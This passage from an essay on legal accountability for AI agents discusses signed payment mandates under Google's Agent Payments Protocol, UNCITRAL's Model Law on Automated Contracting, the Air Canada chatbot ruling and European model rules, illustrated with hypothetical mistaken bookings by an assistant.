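Payment companies have gone furthest in recording what a user authorised, because they need to know who pays when a purchase goes wrong. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which it had developed with more than sixty other organisations. Under the protocol, a user authorises purchases by cryptographically signing digital documents called "mandates", so that anyone can check whose key signed them and whether someone has changed them since. If the user is present, she signs for the exact goods and price. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs a description of it beforehand, with limits such as a maximum price.

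Suppose the leader signs a mandate for a return ticket to Edinburgh on 14 May for less than £120. Her assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for £95, on a train that arrives two hours after her talk. The mandate is good evidence that someone with her key authorised a ticket on those terms and that nobody raised the limit afterwards. If she denied ordering a ticket at all, the railway company could produce the mandate.

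The mandate is much weaker evidence of what she meant. She may have signed it without reading it, and if the assistant drafted it from something she said, it may have left out the time of her talk. If someone else had picked up her unlocked phone and signed, the signature might look the same. The mandate also doesn't show why the assistant chose that train. The train fits her instructions as written, so the bank has no reason to refuse the payment, though she may complain to the provider.

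A similar scheme for email would run into another difficulty. The leader could sign a mandate letting her assistant decline any meeting that can wait until after the 15th, which would prove that she authorised such refusals. But she and a student would disagree about whether his chapter can wait, and a computer can't check that the way it can check whether £95 is less than £120.

### Whom the law binds

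Contract law determines whether the leader is bound by a purchase she never saw. In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can make part of their own law. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this.

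The guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the model law explains that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality of their own. The user doesn't have to know about each step. If it's unclear who the user is, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The drafters also discussed a rule for deciding what a user intended or knew when software acted for her, but left the question to judges.

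Suppose the leader's assistant books a hall for 500 people when she needed one for 50. Under Article 7, the booking is hers, but other rules, such as those on mistakes in contracts, determine whether she has to pay for it. Countries can adopt the optional Article 8, which would prevent the hall's owner from relying on the booking if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and the owner knew, or should have known, that she didn't. An owner who has hosted her workshop for 50 people every spring probably should have known. If she does have to pay, the model law doesn't affect any claim she may have against the provider.

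In the best-known ruling on what a company's AI tells its customers, a British Columbia tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt C$812 in 2024 after he followed incorrect advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline had refused to honour the advice, and the tribunal rejected its argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Medsker and Virmani point out that the case was unusually simple, with one victim, one clear harm and a suitable tribunal. The ruling also concerned a business that the tribunal found hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, so it doesn't show that a careful private user would have to pay.

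Later proposals deal with consumers and the companies that supply their assistants. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, from 2025, cover how suppliers should design assistants, the contracts assistants make, and suppliers' liability to third parties. The liability rules could matter to someone who could otherwise sue only the user. The principles and model rules are meant for legislators and don't bind anyone yet. The European Union has withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI.

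Businesses can settle some of this in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer draft clauses with three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The European Law Institute hasn't yet approved the clauses. Suppose a laboratory tells its system to buy no more than 60 boxes of gloves, but the system orders 500, and the laboratory's contract with the supplier allows orders of up to 1,000. The order is expected if "unexpected" means outside the contract's limits, but unexpected if it means a departure from what the user told the system. Under the third definition, the answer depends on what the parties could reasonably expect from such a system, which might depend on how many gloves the laboratory usually buys. The choice of definition can determine who bears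 the loss, even if nobody was careless.

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which a user may lack if they ask for something lawful and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risk was common knowledge, and separate offences for users who deliberately get around an agent's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. The proposal would give users a strong reason to be careful, but some careful users could still be convicted.

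None of these rules would help much if the assistant turned down a student's request for a meeting. He has no contract with the leader for that half hour, and a polite refusal isn't a crime. He may be able to complain under the university's rules on supervision, but asking the leader why she refused will probably help him more.
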